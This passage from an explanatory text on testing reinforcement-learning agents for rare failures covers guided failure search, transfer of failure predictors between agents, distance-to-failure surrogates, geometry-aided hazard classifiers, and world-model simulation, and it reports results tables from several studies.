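| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
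| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided by f | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

The estimates of the failure rate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing would need about 330,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a fall. An engineer who tested it for as many episodes as it trained could easily conclude that it never falls. Finding a fall took 77 hours of computing time with random testing and six minutes with guidance from the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train.

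The saving is much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding one failure. A search can find the same weakness every time, but estimating the rate requires runs from every region where the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. During random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. The version chosen by guided testing was over three times more reliable than the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

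### Why the shape of danger transfers but its size does not

Uesato and colleagues explain the method with a simplified model in which the chance of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ).

The function g describes how risky each starting condition is compared with the others, and h describes how prone each version of the agent is to failing. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many positives for learning g. The value of h for the final agent remains uncertain, because that agent has hardly failed.

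An error in h affects neither the search nor the estimate. If every score is 100 times too high, the same case still scores highest. In the formula for the failure rate, the average of √f becomes ten times too large and each C / √f becomes ten times too small, so the errors cancel.

Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates the chance of failure. A danger classifier trained this way can therefore rank situations well and still be badly miscalibrated. If its estimates were 100 times too high, a penalty proportional to them, such as Intrinsic Fear's, would also be 100 times too large.

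If the product model holds, the engineer can correct the scores by multiplying them all by one number, the failure rate from step 5 divided by the average score. For small scores, this is almost the same as the intercept shift used in recalibration.

### When old failures mislead

The continuation approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. A robot that has learned to pass obstacles safely but still slips on open floor violates the product model, because its early failures are a misleading guide to where it fails now. An agent can also reach situations that its earlier versions never saw, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found a new way to die. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

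The estimate of the failure rate is right on average if every possible failure has a score above zero. But a failure with a tiny score gets almost no test runs, so the estimate usually leaves it out and is too low. The humanoid's predictor partly guards against this by comparing each pose with the 32 most similar ones on record and moving its score towards 0.5 when none of them is close. Engineers can also run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

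In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated old failures become. They reran most of the starting configurations from three agents' training logs, using the final agent.

| Task | Configurations run again | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate of the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
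| Keeping a humanoid upright | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving on a track | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

In the parking task, about 60% of the old failures had disappeared, and about 30% of the final agent's failures were in configurations that the log recorded as safe. The humanoid's failure rate hardly changed, but more than half of the configurations in which it fell were different. Learning probably explains only part of these changes. The same agent can succeed on one run of a configuration and fail on another, so a single label is noisy.

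The accuracy of the ranking changed much less than the labels did. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the old labels and tested it on configurations it had not seen. Its areas under the ROC curve for the three tasks were 0.65, 0.71 and 0.70 against the old labels, and 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 against the new ones. This supports the idea that the relative danger of configurations carries over from the old labels to the new ones, although areas this close to the chance level of 0.5 had little room to fall.

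Failure predictors lose more performance when they are trained on failures from a different agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on one agent and tested them on another in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. The table gives the predictors' average precision.

| Task | Trained on other agents | Trained on the tested agent | Trained on another agent, then updated with 150,000 tests |
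|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing prey as a team | 0.074 and 0.081 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Navigating without collisions | 0.119 and 0.306 | 0.668 | 0.592 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.123 and 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.267 |

For the update, 80% of the tests started from states that the predictor scored above 0.5, and the rest started from random states. Without the random tests, average precision in the pursuit task reached only 0.127, because testing never found the failures in states that the predictor rated as safe.

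Limited to 10,000 tests, Yang and colleagues combined three existing predictors, adjusting only their weights. In the navigation task, this gave an average precision of 0.541, compared with 0.213 from retraining a single predictor. But one of the three had been trained on the tested agent's own data, so the experiment shows that relatively few tests can identify the right predictor when it already exists, which is easier than building one from other agents' failures.

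### Near misses instead of yes-or-no labels

A label of "safe" doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) replace the label with a distance to failure when there are too few failures to train a classifier. For a humanoid, they use the smallest gap between the height of its abdomen and the limits that count as a fall. For a car on a track, they use its greatest distance from the centre line. For a parking car, they use the length of the episode, because a long episode suggests that the agent had difficulty parking. They train a network to predict the distance to failure from the starting configuration, then search for configurations where the prediction is closest to failure.

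Every uneventful episode now provides some information about danger, so learning depends less on the number of failures. The table shows the average number of failures each method found among 100 proposed configurations.

| Task | Failures in the training data | Replaying old failures | Yes-or-no classifier | Distance predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 17 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 318 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
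| Driving | 13 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The number of failures does not explain the pattern in the table, although Biagiola and Tonella recommend distances for cases with few failures. The humanoid had the most failures and gained the most from distances, while the parking car had only 17 failures and gained nothing. The choice of distance may matter more. Abdomen height and distance from the centre line measure the failure directly, whereas episode length is an indirect sign of trouble. Judged by episode length, a car that narrowly misses another one and then parks quickly would look very safe.

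Predicting distances can also work worse than predicting labels. In the DreamTest experiments, which had between 132 and 836 failures per task, Xu and colleagues found that a distance predictor ranked configurations less well than a yes-or-no classifier on all three tasks. For parking, the area under the ROC curve was 0.57 for the distance predictor and 0.65 for the classifier.

Converting a predicted distance into a probability of collision requires an assumption about the most extreme cases. If an agent's average clearance from obstacles is 3.72 standard deviations above zero and clearances follow a normal distribution, the chance of a collision is 0.0001. If they follow a distribution with the same mean and spread but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the chance is about 0.0024, or 24 times as high. The two curves look similar over the range where most of the data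 lie, so distinguishing them requires data on actual collisions or very near misses.

### Adding physical knowledge to a few labels

Some failures take a lot of human effort to record because a person has to rescue the robot. In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled rover through a forest until it got stuck, and recorded the camera images from just before each rescue. They collected 124 images of dangerous situations from 40 rescues, 29 involving pale fallen logs and 11 involving dark, stubby pieces of wood. The data also included 2,817 images of normal driving.

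They started from a large image network that others had trained on general photographs. After they fine-tuned it on images of one hazard, its F2 score was about 0.95 on that hazard but about 0.01 on the other, below the 0.04 expected from random guessing. The network had apparently learned what the particular obstacles or their surroundings looked like, rather than what makes an obstacle dangerous to a rover.

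GAFT adds some geometry before the network sees any hazard labels:

1. It takes 15,223 images with depth measurements, which a different, four-legged robot recorded in a forest, and estimates where the ground lies in each one.
2. It marks everything that sticks up between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground within five metres of the robot, giving more weight to nearer objects.
3. It trains small additional layers so that the network's attention falls on the marked areas. A penalty keeps the network's overall description of each image close to the original.
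4. It freezes the network and trains a simple linear classifier on the hazard images, which need no depth measurements.

On the hazard left out of training, GAFT raised the F2 score from 0.061 for the original network to 0.376 and cut the false-negative rate from 95% to 64%. Results varied widely with the random starting point of the geometry training, and the best version reached an F2 score of 0.57.

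The classifier still missed nearly two thirds of the dangerous images of a new hazard. Its average precision was 75%, partly because about 4% of the test images were dangerous. The averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.5%. Danger is far rarer in the million-step log, so fewer than one alarm in 100 there would be real.

The geometric rule is biased toward objects that stick up from the ground, as both hazards in the test do. It misses holes, deep mud and steep drops, and it marks tall grass that the rover could drive through. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to transfer between the two hazards they tested.

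### Simulated and imagined failures

Engineers can collect as many failures as they need by letting an agent crash in a simulator. Bai and colleagues trained their danger predictor on a simulated lunar lander, with 12,600 safe examples per failure, and a simulated two-legged walker, with 15,600. For the lander, the first stage of their system filtered out 95% of the safe examples and kept 99.3% of the dangerous ones, which reduced the imbalance to about 630 to one. The complete system had a false-negative rate of 0.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% for the lander, and 6.9% and 8.3% for the walker. On the million-step log, the walker's rates would mean about seven misses and 83,000 false alarms.

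These results apply to failures in the same simulator. A real robot may slip in ways that the simulator does not reproduce. Saunders and colleagues point out that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, although tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. The engineer also decides how often simulated failures occur, so the scores need the odds correction before use. The correction cannot make up for simulated failures that look different from real ones.

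Simulated failures can add to the training data, but the final test still needs real ones. If a classifier catches all 1,000 simulated crashes in a test, its miss rate on simulated crashes is very likely low, but its miss rate on real crashes could still be high.

When running a simulator is itself expensive, a network can learn to imitate it. The DreamTest system of Xu and colleagues trains such a network, called a *world model*, on the step-by-step records in an agent's training log. Given a starting configuration, the world model predicts the agent's next action and the resulting state, then uses that state to predict the next action, and so on until the imagined episode ends. At each step it also predicts the probability that the episode ends there and, if so, that it ends in failure. The danger score of one imagined episode is

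sum over steps of (probability of ending at this step) × (probability that this ending is a failure),

and the system averages the scores of several imagined episodes.

DreamTest learns from the same failures as an ordinary classifier, but it also uses what happened at every step of the safe episodes. Its area under the precision-recall curve, measured against the final agent's behaviour, exceeded that of the best alternative by 97% for parking, 12% for the humanoid and 39% for driving. The 97% gain for parking was small in absolute terms, from 0.061 to 0.120. In a search for new failures with 50 real tests per method, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best alternatives. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

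Imagined episodes have the same gaps as the log. The world model learns to recognise failure only from recorded endings, so it has no examples of a kind of failure that never occurred in training. It also learns the agent's behaviour from a log that includes earlier versions of the agent, so imagined episodes may contain mistakes that the final agent no longer makes.
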